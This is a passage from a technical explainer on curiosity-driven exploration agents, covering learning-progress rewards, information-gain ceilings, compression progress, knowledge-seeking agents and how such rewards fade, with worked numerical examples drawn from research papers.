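The other two changes affect how the robot chooses actions. The robot now picks regions at random, with probabilities that depend on their learning progress, instead of always going to the region with the most progress. A new mode of exploration combines learning progress with the older strategy of going where predictions are worst. The robot still takes completely random actions, typically 30% of the time.

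Baranes and Oudeyer report that R-IAC learned far better than IAC in a complex space, most of which was either trivial or unlearnable. *Active learning and artificial curiosity*, another page on Oudeyer's site, adds that R-IAC allowed robots to learn hand-eye coordination efficiently. These results don't show what a robot would do after learning everything.

R-IAC still chooses actions and learns what follows from them, whereas its successor, SAGG-RIAC (SAGG stands for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation), chooses a goal and learns which actions lead to it. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) describes the system as having two levels. The upper level sets goals, such as positions for the robot's hand. The lower level works on a shorter time scale and tries out actions to reach the current goal, which improves the robot's model of which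 actions produce which results.

The reward at the upper level is competence progress, and *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011) explains how the system computes it. After each attempt, the robot rates its competence by how close the final state came to the goal. It divides the space of goals into regions and measures how much its competence in each region has improved over its most recent goals there. It starts with random goals so that the regions can acquire different values, then favours regions where its competence is improving. In one mode, it picks a promising region and sets a new goal close to the one it did worst on there.

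Suppose a robot arm used to miss goals on the near side of a table by 12 cm on average and now misses them by 5 cm. The near side is worth more practice because the arm is improving there. Goals on the far side are out of reach, and the arm misses them by 40 cm however often it tries, so they bring no reward. The near side will also stop bringing reward once the arm hits every goal there. A robot that chose its hardest goals would keep reaching for the far side, just as a robot rewarded for prediction error keeps watching static.

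A robot rewarded for competence progress on goals may still have more to learn when its predictions have little room left to improve. For example, it may be able to predict that its hand will miss a cup long before it can pick the cup up. SAGG-RIAC still picks its goals from a space that the designer defined in advance, although later agents invent some of their own goals.

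## Is there a limit to the total reward such a drive can earn?

In the room with four displays, the agent could earn at most 1.0 in total. Total information gain is similarly limited by the agent's initial uncertainty about what kind of world it is in. Compression progress has no fixed ceiling, because the history the agent compresses keeps growing. An agent can go on exploring forever even if its total reward is limited.

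### Information gain and initial uncertainty

An agent that earns information gain starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, known as its *prior*. After every observation it raises the probability of the worlds that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. The *entropy* of a set of probabilities measures the agent's uncertainty in bits:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

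With sixteen equally likely worlds, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Once the agent knows for certain which world it is in, the entropy is zero.

The information gain that an agent should expect from its next observation equals the expected fall in entropy. Write H₀ for the entropy of the prior and Hₜ for the expected entropy after t observations. The expected total over T observations is then

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T.

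The middle terms cancel, as they did for the errors on the displays. Entropy cannot be negative, so the expected total reward cannot exceed the entropy of the prior.

An agent facing sixteen equally likely worlds can therefore expect to earn at most 4 bits over its lifetime. It could earn them by asking four yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining worlds, or by making one observation that identifies the world. If it has no way to answer one of the four questions, it earns 3 bits and can't tell which of the two remaining worlds it is in. Static adds nothing to the total, because random pixels are equally likely in all sixteen worlds and seeing them doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

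This limit holds on average, but a single life can differ from the average. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, measure the gain from an observation as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new beliefs to the old ones, which is never negative. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead uses the fall in entropy, which can be negative. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a machine is working. A faulty machine always hums during a test, while a working one hums in one test out of nine. A hum makes the two possibilities equally likely, which raises the agent's entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The first measure gives a reward of 0.74 bits, and the second gives a penalty of 0.53 bits. Averaged over both results of the test, each measure gives 0.27 bits.

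With the second measure, an agent's rewards over its life add up to its initial entropy minus its present entropy, so the total cannot exceed the ceiling. With the first measure, an agent whose beliefs swing back and forth is rewarded for every swing. Sun and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 samples from a source with three possible outcomes. The sum of the single-step gains rose steadily, while the distance between the current and initial beliefs fluctuated and ended far below that sum.

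The average also depends on the agent's own prior. Suppose it gives one world a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among a thousand others. The entropy is only about 0.02 bits. But if the agent learns from a single observation that it is in one of the unlikely worlds, the divergence is about 20 bits.

### Infinitely many worlds and 2 bits

Having more possible worlds doesn't necessarily raise the limit on total reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that faces infinitely many possible worlds but can expect to earn only 2 bits in total.

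The agent has a machine with an alarm that either never rings or rings once, after an unknown delay. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to permanent silence, 1/4 to a ring at the first check, 1/8 to a ring at the second, and so on. The entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + … = 2 bits.

At startup, the agent makes an irreversible choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. In play mode, it doesn't learn this, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. It can listen for the alarm in either mode.

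Inspection yields 1 bit at once. Half the time, it shows that the alarm will ring, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about when, so listening adds 1 bit on average, for an expected total of 2 bits. In play mode, the agent has to learn everything by listening. Ten silent checks reduce the probability of a later ring to 1 in 1,025, and more silence reduces it further, but never to zero. Over an infinite life, the expected total is again 2 bits.

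The total is therefore the same for an agent that gets the answer at the start and for one that may never be quite sure of it. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspecting earns the most if the designer counts only a fixed number of steps, or *discounts* later rewards so that each counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, and they state that AI assistants contributed to the proofs, so its harder results deserve some caution, though the 2-bit total is easy to check by hand.

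On the same machine, an agent rewarded for surprising observations does best in play mode under any discount, because the random colours on the display keep surprising it, like a noisy TV.

### When the initial entropy is infinite

The ceiling disappears if the prior has infinite entropy. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1. No finite number of bits can specify that probability exactly, and each flip improves the estimate a little. The expected total reward grows like the logarithm of the number of flips. If all values start out equally likely, it is about 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. Each additional bit requires about four times as many flips in total.

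Infinite entropy doesn't guarantee unlimited reward, because the agent may have no way to observe most of what it doesn't know. Sun and colleagues point out that if an agent's observations depend only on the sign of an unknown number, it can learn only the sign. It can then earn at most 1 bit of reward, even though it may be uncertain about infinitely many digits.

The agent's senses also limit how fast the total can grow. An observation with four possible outcomes can't yield more than 2 bits on average, so a million of them can't yield more than 2 million bits. This limit fails if the number of possible outcomes keeps growing. Sun and colleagues imagine an endless row of slot machines. The first has one possible outcome, the second has two, and so on. The first pull of the nth machine yields an expected gain of roughly log n. If new machines become available quickly enough, the largest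 gain grows faster than any discount can shrink it. They conclude that the sum over an infinite life is meaningful only if the total information in the environment, or how fast it grows, is limited. Counting rewards only over a finite lifetime, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) does, also keeps the sum finite.

### Rewards that depend on the route

The terms cancel for information gain because its expected value is the change in a single quantity, the entropy. Some other measures of how much beliefs have changed lack this property, so an agent rewarded by them can earn more total reward by learning less.

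Viteri and colleagues show this with sixteen equally likely worlds, each labelled by a different combination of four bits. The agent chooses once between two sources. One reveals all four bits in a single observation, while the other reveals three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The totals without a discount are:

| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
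|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in the probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

The reward is easiest to follow when it is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. When the agent learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds drop to zero and the rest double in probability, so the changes add up to 1 whether sixteen worlds remained or two. When it learns all four bits at once, the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 15/16 + 15/16, or about 1.88. A single update can never earn more than 2, but the total over several updates can, since ten successive halvings earn 10.

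An agent that maximises the Hellinger or absolute reward will therefore choose the source that withholds the fourth bit. It makes the same choice with discounting, as long as each step of delay reduces a reward by no more than 10%. Both rewards favour inspection in the alarm example, so the mistake depends on the environment. Information gain and the Brier reward avoid it more generally. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many worlds and the prior rules out none of them, a source that reveals strictly less always gives a lower undiscounted total of either of these two rewards.

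### The total for compression progress

To measure compression progress, the agent has to compare two compressors on the same history, but that history is longer at each new comparison. The papers discussed so far don't give a formula for the total reward. The derivation below is not taken from them, but it only rearranges Schmidhuber's definition of the reward.

Let h₀ be the history at the start and p₀ the first compressor. After the agent adds observation t, the history is hₜ, and the agent replaces compressor pₜ₋₁ with pₜ. The reward is

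rₜ = C(pₜ₋₁, hₜ) − C(pₜ, hₜ).

Now let nₜ be the number of bits the new observation cost when the agent first saw it, which is the amount by which it lengthened the old compressor's code:

nₜ = C(pₜ₋₁, hₜ) − C(pₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁).

Solving this for C(pₜ₋₁, hₜ) and substituting it into the reward gives

rₜ = C(pₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁) + nₜ − C(pₜ, hₜ).

When these rewards are added up, the code lengths cancel except for the first and the last:

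total = C(p₀, h₀) + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T) − C(p_T, h_T).

In words, the total is the starting code length, plus the bits needed to encode each new observation when it was first seen, minus the final code length. This is the number of bits saved by encoding the whole history in hindsight instead of encoding each observation as it arrives. The formula assumes that the agent loses reward whenever its compressor gets worse.

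We can check this with the lamp that repeats red, blue, red, green. The initial model took 10 bits, and the 400 flashes took 2 bits each, or 800 in all. The final code took 50 bits. The total reward is therefore 10 + 800 − 50 = 760 bits, which is the sum of the two rewards, 180 and 580.

Watching a fair coin doesn't raise the total reward, because each flip takes 1 bit to encode when the agent first sees it and still takes 1 bit in the final code. The total rises when the agent finds a regularity in data it has already encoded at full length. Suppose a world keeps supplying new patterns, each of which takes 200 bits to encode before the agent understands it and 50 bits afterwards. Each pattern adds 150 bits to the total, so the total has no limit unless the patterns run out.

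These amounts can be far larger than the information gain from the same discovery. If the agent had known from the start that the lamp followed one of sixteen equally likely rules, finding the right one would have gained it only 4 bits. An agent that weighs all sixteen rules from the first flash also has much less to save. Its predictions give the true sequence at least 1/16 of the probability that the right rule gives it, so its code for the flashes is at most 4 bits longer than the right rule's. Most of the 760 bits came from the compressor being slow to try the right rule.

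Viteri and colleagues also notice that each step's reward is measured on a different history, so the rewards need not cancel completely. They construct two description languages in which an ideal learner always finds the shortest two-part code. In the first language, the shortest code for any history uses a copy of the entire history as its model. Each new observation makes the copy out of date, and replacing it saves at least 1 bit, so the total reward is infinite whatever the agent does, even if it only ever looks at a blank wall. In the second language, the shortest code always uses an empty model, so only the first update can earn a reward and the total is finite. Both languages are contrived, but they satisfy the usual mathematical conditions for an optimal language. Knowing how much there is to learn about the world is therefore not enough to tell whether the total is finite.

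In another of their examples, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world, the other returns the result of a coin flip, and every later observation repeats the first. Either button therefore produces an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones, with equal probability. A compressor with no information about which button is which can't distinguish them by these patterns, so the expected reward for a given way of acting is the same however the buttons are wired. Therefore, under at least one wiring, an agent can earn the highest possible total by pressing the uninformative button. An agent that knew the wiring and was rewarded for information gain would get 1 bit from the informative button and nothing from the other.

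Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that this result is limited. They prove only that at least one of the best policies fails under one of the wirings, and they leave open what would happen if the compressor also knew the possible worlds and the wiring.

### What an agent that seeks information learns

Information gain has the clearest ceiling, and there are also proofs about what an agent learns by pursuing it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Early versions seek observations they considered improbable. This works in a deterministic world, because an observation can surprise the agent only if it doesn't yet know which world it is in. Orseau proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal for this goal. However, *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that in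 a random world, a noisy TV can trap such an agent.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, can start with any countable list of possible environments and any prior over them. They focused mainly on the list of all computable environments, including random ones, with higher prior probabilities for those that shorter programs describe. They prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, not only what it will see next. They also show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps.

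Because the agent maximises the sum of its future gains, it has a reason to avoid traps, which are places where it can't learn anything and can't leave. Entering one would mean giving up everything it could have learned elsewhere. The agent can act on this reason if its beliefs give it some warning, but avoiding these traps isn't the same as exploring safely.

Viteri and colleagues explain that the result about untaken actions depends on assumptions about the prior and the length of the future, and that it concerns what could still happen from the point the agent has reached. It doesn't cover opportunities the agent has already lost. In the four-bit example, an agent that chose the slower source could predict everything that might happen from then on and still not know the fourth bit.

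*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested KL-KSA against the surprise-seeking agents in a 10-by-10 maze, where one tile held a dispenser that gave out rewards at random 75% of the time. When the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location, the surprise-seeking agents found it and stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. When the agents also had to learn the layout and the reward rate, KL-KSA explored far more than the others. In the illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, ignored the rewards, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because it kept refining its estimate of the reward rate on each one.

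These agents need to plan, since the most informative place may lie beyond places where they learn nothing. Sun and colleagues derive the optimal plan by working backwards from the end of the agent's life. The value of an action is its expected gain plus the expected gain from the best actions that could follow. Calculating this exactly quickly becomes impractical, because with 2 actions and 60 possible observations, looking five steps ahead means considering about 25 billion sequences. They therefore let the agent plan as if its beliefs would stay the same, take one action, update its beliefs and plan again. They prove that in a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, the values computed this way approach the exact ones in relative terms.

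They tested the method in a world with two groups of five states at either end of a 50-state corridor. Movements within the groups were random, with odds the agent had to learn, while movements in the corridor were completely predictable. Sun and colleagues compared their planner with three other agents:

- An agent that acted at random had trouble getting through the corridor.
- An agent that learned the value of actions from the information gains it had received got stuck in the first group, because a few attempts taught it nearly everything about the corridor and the reward for entering it vanished.
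- An agent that always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain did travel between the groups, but learned more slowly than the planner.

They show only one typical run of 4,000 steps, but it illustrates how local fading can keep a short-sighted agent away from a part of the world it could still learn about.

### Why a ceiling doesn't bring the agent to rest

A ceiling limits the sum of the rewards, but an agent that always picks the highest expected reward chooses only by how the rewards rank. Robots that use intelligent adaptive curiosity make this kind of *relative choice* when they go to the region with the most progress. Dividing every reward by a million would not change what such an agent does.

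For example, an agent has two machines, each with a button. On each machine, a bell either never rings or rings once, on a certain press, with the same probabilities as the alarm. The prior for each machine has an entropy of 2 bits, so the agent can expect to gain at most 4 bits in total. Each silent press lowers the expected gain from the next press on that machine, so the agent switches to the machine it has pressed less often. After 20 silent presses on each, the next press offers only about 0.00001 bits, but no other action offers more. There is a 1 in 4 chance that neither bell will ever ring, in which case the agent will alternate between the machines forever.

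Sun and colleagues prove something similar for their planner in a finite environment where every state is reachable. The expected gain from trying an action in a given state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times the agent has tried it there, but the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The total reward has no ceiling in that environment because the agent is estimating exact probabilities, as it was with the coin. The example of the two machines shows that the agent would have kept trying actions even if the total had a ceiling.

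An agent may also keep moving after its expected reward has reached exactly zero. In the simpler version of the maze, KL-KSA considered 100 possible locations for the dispenser, so it could earn at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action, including standing still, had the same value. The agent broke ties at random, so it wandered around the maze.

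To stop, the agent needs an *absolute choice*, which compares the expected reward with a fixed threshold or with the cost of acting. Suppose it presses a button only if it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits. On average, each press then uses up at least 0.01 of the 4 bits available, so the expected number of presses can't exceed 400. In fact the agent gives up on each machine after ten silent presses, when there is still a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the bell would have rung.

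Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent of this kind called BayesExp. It normally pursues an outside reward, but explores for a while when the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold. The designer can lower this threshold towards zero over time, so that the agent eventually investigates even small remaining uncertainties. In the example of the two machines, an agent that had given up after ten silent presses would start pressing again once its threshold fell below 0.006 bits.

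## Does the reward fade when, and only when, there is nothing left to learn?

An agent that stops exploring when its expected reward falls below a threshold needs a good estimate of how much it can still learn. If the estimate is wrong, the reward can fade while the agent still has something to learn (*false boredom*) or continue when it has nothing left to learn (*false interest*). An agent that pursues information gain can avoid both errors in theory, because it starts with a list of every world it might be in. An agent whose world model is a neural network has no such list and must judge its progress from the network's errors.

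### A small difference between two noisy errors

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. One round of training may improve the predictions only slightly, while the error varies a lot from one observation to the next.

Suppose a network's error averages 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training lowers the average to 0.499. If the agent subtracts one error made after the training from one made before it, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is 140 times the progress of 0.001. To reduce that standard deviation to half the progress, the agent would have to average 80,000 errors from each network. Testing both networks on the same observations removes much of the variation, because an observation that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, but the agent then has to keep a copy of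 the old network.

In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) define a progress reward as the log probability that the current network gives to an observation, minus the log probability that the network gave it k updates earlier. In base 2, this difference is the number of bits saved on that observation. They expected the reward to vanish once the network had converged, since the old and new versions would then agree.

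In one task, a simulated car had to escape from a valley. The network predicting the car's motion converged so fast that the intrinsic reward was exactly zero, and the agent did poorly. Achiam and Sastry call the convergence premature but unsurprising in such a simple environment. If the network could already predict the car's motion everywhere in the valley, zero was the correct reward, even though the agent hadn't learned to get out. Rewarding progress in prediction produces a better world model, but that doesn't guarantee success at the task.

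Rewarding the improbability of each observation, a form of prediction error, worked better overall than rewarding progress. In the Atari game Freeway, all ten runs with the improbability reward scored points, compared with eight with the progress reward and six with no intrinsic reward. Comparing the network with its version from ten updates ago, instead of one, made the progress reward work much worse in the tasks with simulated bodies but had almost no effect in the Atari games, a difference Achiam and Sastry couldn't explain.

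Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, describe the choice of k, which sets how far back the comparison reaches, as a trade-off. If k is too small, the agent may give up on things that are hard but learnable, and if it is too large, the agent overestimates how much it will still learn. The agent also has to store every version of its model in between, and Kim and colleagues consider more than three copies impractical for deep networks.

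The agent keeps a single old network that slowly follows the new one. After each update, every old weight becomes 0.9995 times itself plus 0.0005 times the corresponding new weight. If the new network stops changing, the gap between the two sets of weights halves about every 1,400 updates. This keeps the agent from quitting during a short plateau, but it can also prolong the reward after learning has ended.

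The agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and could only turn to look at different spheres. One sphere stayed still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and the rest imitated living things, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. With the progress reward, the agent needed fewer observations than with any rival method to learn seven of eight lifelike behaviours, and it reached the lowest final error for six. However, the error bars come from the best five of ten runs, and the network received the positions of the visible objects instead of working them out from images.

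### A network that predicts the old error

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict how large the old world model's error would have been, so they don't have to store the old model. They call this method Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It resembles the 1991 companion network that learned to estimate the reliability of Schmidhuber's world model.

LPM works in a cycle:

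1. The world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error in a queue that keeps only recent entries, 100 of them in the maze experiment.
2. After a fixed number of steps, the agent trains the world model on its stored observations and the second network on the queue. All the errors in the queue come from before this update, so the second network learns what error to expect from the old world model.
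3. Until the next update, the agent receives the following reward for each observation:

reward = predicted log error of the old model − actual log error of the new model.

The agent gets no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. It can add the intrinsic reward to an outside one, with a weight the designer chooses.

Here are four invented cases, with natural logarithms.

| Observation | Expected old error | New error | Reward |
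|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern the model is learning | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Pattern the model has mastered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One frame of static | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Another frame of static | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The rewards for static are small and cancel on average. An image also has thousands of pixels, so if their noise is independent, the error for the whole image hardly changes from frame to frame.

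The logarithm makes the reward depend on the ratio of the two errors. Halving an error earns 0.69 whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The earlier ceiling on the total reward held because an error can't fall below zero. But the logarithm of an error has no lower limit, so an agent that could keep halving its error would earn the same reward each time. In practice, errors level off because of noise or the limits of the network.

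### What Hou and colleagues prove

Hou and colleagues relate an idealised version of this reward to information gain. They average the old log error over all the weights the agent considered possible before it saw the data, and take the new log error from weights that fit the data well. They then prove that

reward ≥ information gain / c,

where c is a positive constant. They also prove that the reward is zero if the information gain is zero. The converse holds if weights that produce different errors always give the data different probabilities.

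The theorem assumes that the weights affect the probability of the data only through the mean squared error. Hou and colleagues justify this assumption with a model in which each observation is a predictable value plus independent Gaussian noise. In the simplest case, c is n/2 for n data points. If 1,000 data points yield an information gain of 5 (in natural units), the theorem guarantees a reward of at least 0.01.

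Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which would mean that a larger gain always brings a larger reward. Their inequality doesn't establish this, because when c is 1, it allows a gain of 1 to come with a reward of 5 and a gain of 2 with a reward of 3. The theorem also averages over many possible world models, whereas the second network in LPM averages the errors of one old model on recent observations.

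Hou and colleagues use a second theorem to argue that the agent needs this average. If it used a single old model instead, they say, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. But this can happen only if the old model fits the data better than the new one, which is impossible when the new model is the best possible fit, as they recommend in the first theorem. The main support for LPM therefore comes from its experiments.

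Even in the ideal case, a reward of zero means only that the agent learned nothing from the data it just studied. It might still learn something from more training on the same data or from visiting another place.

### Results with and without noise

The most direct test of fading used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward for both transitions fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. The reward from AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to do so and would have drawn an agent towards the random images for part of that time. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving the random images a higher reward.

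Hou and colleagues compared the agents under three conditions in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, EDT visited the most places, 1,276 on average, and LPM was almost equal at about 1,269 (inferred from the published averages). LPM visited the most when one wall showed static (1,434 places, its best result and about two-thirds of the maze) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340).

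The results were less favourable to LPM in another car-in-a-valley task. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers.

| What the agent receives a reward for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
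|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Observations unlike earlier ones (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error in imitating a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |

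LPM came only fifth out of seven without noise, but first with it. Its lead over the ensemble of world models with noise was 6 percentage points, while its results had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points over five runs.

The lower coverage without noise could be false boredom, but the network may also have learned to predict cells the car never reached, since the same laws of motion apply throughout the valley. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would then have no reason to visit those cells. Coverage alone can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure what the agent still had to learn.

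LPM was also best in four of six comparisons across three Atari games, each played with and without added noise. In a grid world with deadly lava, it did about as well as the 2017 method that rewards prediction error in learned features.

The most informative test of fading was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The intrinsic reward gradually declined as the agent explored the part of the game it could reach. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a region it hadn't seen before, the intrinsic reward jumped, and the agent went on to score. Rival methods needed 40 to 50 million steps to reach a comparable score.

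The low reward before the jump correctly reflected how little the agent had left to learn in the places it knew, but it still had plenty to learn elsewhere in the game. A progress reward depends on observations, so it can't reflect what the agent could learn in places it hasn't observed. The jump came after the agent had entered the region, so something other than that jump, such as chance or a small remaining reward along the way, probably led it there.

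### Finished or only stalled?

Suppose an agent has studied a record for a long time and its compressor has stopped improving. The agent may have found all the structure in the record, or it may need to search for longer. If the record consists of the digits of π, for example, the agent may make no progress until it finds a formula that compresses nearly the whole record at once.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can help distinguish these cases. For any record, they plot the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given computing time, as that time increases. With very little time, the shortest program contains the record itself, so the curve starts at the record's length. It drops whenever more time lets a shorter program finish, and eventually reaches the record's Kolmogorov complexity. For a neural network, they suggest replacing computing time with training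 steps, and program length with the number of bits needed to encode the weights and the remaining errors.

Their argument is based on counting. The shortest description of a record has some bits that describe its structure and some that are random. Records with the same structure differ only in their random bits, so a structure that leaves r random bits fits about 2ʳ records.

Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits, and the last drop came when the agent reached 100 bits of structure. It has since searched up to 130 bits without finding another. If there is no further drop, the other 900 bits are random, so there are about 2⁹⁰⁰ possible records. If there is another drop, at least 130 bits are structure, which leaves at most 870 random bits and roughly 2⁸⁷⁰ records. Records with no further drop therefore outnumber those with one by about 2³⁰, or a billion, to one.

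The *stagnation length* in this example is 30 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of another drop, so expected progress falls exponentially. The formula is reliable only for long stagnation because it includes a correction that can multiply the chance by some power of the record's length. The billion in this example is therefore only an illustration.

The chance also depends on the *prior*, which here means an assumption about which records the agent is likely to meet.

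| Prior | Rough chance of another drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length: records of the same length are equally likely | 1 in a billion | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic: records with short programs are more likely | 1 in a million | 435 bits |
| Speed: records with short, fast programs are more likely | almost zero | 435 bits |

Under the algorithmic prior, further drops are more likely and larger, which makes expected progress almost 190,000 times as high as under the length prior. Expected progress still falls exponentially as stagnation continues. Under the speed prior, another drop is almost impossible, because records that need a very slow program are extremely unlikely.

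Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain on their project page that the shape of the curve before the last drop is irrelevant for their purposes, so the number and size of earlier drops hardly matter. They contrast this with methods that choose an activity by the amount of recent progress, as Baranes and Oudeyer's robots do. Under their theory, a small discovery made just now is a better sign of further progress than a large one followed by a long plateau. Any further drop is also likely to come soon. If the next bit of search finds nothing, about half of the remaining chance of another drop is gone.

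### Tests on three simple computing systems

The theory measures stagnation in bits of structure, not seconds. To convert bits into time, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so one extra bit can correspond to more time than any physical computer could run. A plateau of a month or a year may therefore count as almost no stagnation in the theory.

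To see whether the pattern also holds for realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length in three systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps per program:

- **2-tag systems** repeatedly remove two symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. There were about 120 million programs.
- **Rule 110** updates a row of cells according to each cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. There were about 34 million programs, with lengths of up to 25 bits.
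- **Brainfuck** is a programming language with only eight instructions, of which the experiment used seven. There were about 2.3 billion programs, with up to 11 instructions each.

Many outputs come from several programs with different lengths and running times, so each of these outputs has a real curve. In all three systems, the average remaining progress went to zero as the time since the last drop increased. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where useful programs need some time to get started.

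These tests support using recent progress as a guide, but they involve tiny programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber counted any program still running after 100,000 steps as one that never stops, so the tests couldn't detect later breakthroughs. They also used the best program available at each running time. A neural network may stall because its training method misses an improvement that another method would find, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber simply assume a well-calibrated system will stay close to the best possible curve.

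They also doubt that recency is all that matters in the real world. Weather, living things and fractals such as the Mandelbrot set seem to have regularities at many levels, so a long history of steady discoveries might be a good reason to expect more. None of their three priors captures this, so the abstract of the conference version, *Position*, stresses that the link between past and future progress depends heavily on which objects the learner encounters.

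### Leaving too early or staying too long

No agent can be certain that it has finished, because it is impossible in general to prove that a record has no shorter description. A perfect compressor and one about to make a breakthrough can both receive zero reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that every possible pattern of plateaus and drops occurs for some records. Giving up after a long plateau may be the best policy on average, but the agent will sometimes abandon a record just before a large discovery.

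In the room with four displays, the hard pattern looked just like static at first. An agent that waited one more interval before giving up on a display would have kept watching the hard pattern, but it would also have watched more static.

False boredom is harder to correct than false interest. An agent that stays too long with static keeps collecting evidence that it isn't improving, so a good measure of progress will eventually make it leave. But if it leaves a learnable activity too early, it stops collecting the evidence that could make it return. Occasional random actions, like those of the robots with intelligent adaptive curiosity, may not be enough if the agent needs thousands of consecutive attempts before it starts to improve.

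An agent can also use what it knows about the material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that it could learn different expectations for different kinds of object, for example that noisy records plateau early while a mathematical proof may reward long study. These expectations would help the agent decide how long to wait, but it would have to learn them from experience with similar objects.

### When a mastered task pays again

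A neural network can also get worse at something it has mastered. The same weights usually serve many activities, so training on one can overwrite what the network learned about another. Intelligent adaptive curiosity avoids this by giving each region its own expert. LPM trains its world model on stored observations as well as new ones, which should reduce forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose a robot picks up a cup in 90% of its attempts and no longer earns any reward for practising. While it learns to open drawers, its success rate with the cup falls to 60%. If it then practises until it is back at 90%, it earns 0.3, the gain in its success rate, for a skill it had already learned. The robot did have something to relearn, so this isn't false interest. But the reward for a particular skill may fade only temporarily, even if nothing in the world has changed.

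However, the robot may have no incentive to go back. If it counts the fall in its success rate as progress of −0.3, it will rank the cup below activities where nothing is changing, just when it needs to practise. The usual way to detect forgetting is to use *absolute learning progress*, the size of the change in performance in either direction. The fall then gives the cup a score of 0.3, which draws the robot back. The robot still has to try the cup occasionally to detect the fall.

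The rewards from the fall and the recovery add up to zero with ordinary progress, but to 0.6 with absolute progress. Under absolute progress, the total reward therefore has no limit if the robot keeps forgetting and relearning, whether by accident or on purpose.

Absolute progress also weakens the protection against noise, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel. In the earlier noisy region, ordinary progress averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If these fluctuations follow a normal distribution, absolute progress averages about 0.05 for as long as the robot keeps measuring it. A robot that picks the highest score would then often choose the noisy region over a skill that was improving by only 0.02.

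## Do people and infants lose interest when they stop improving?

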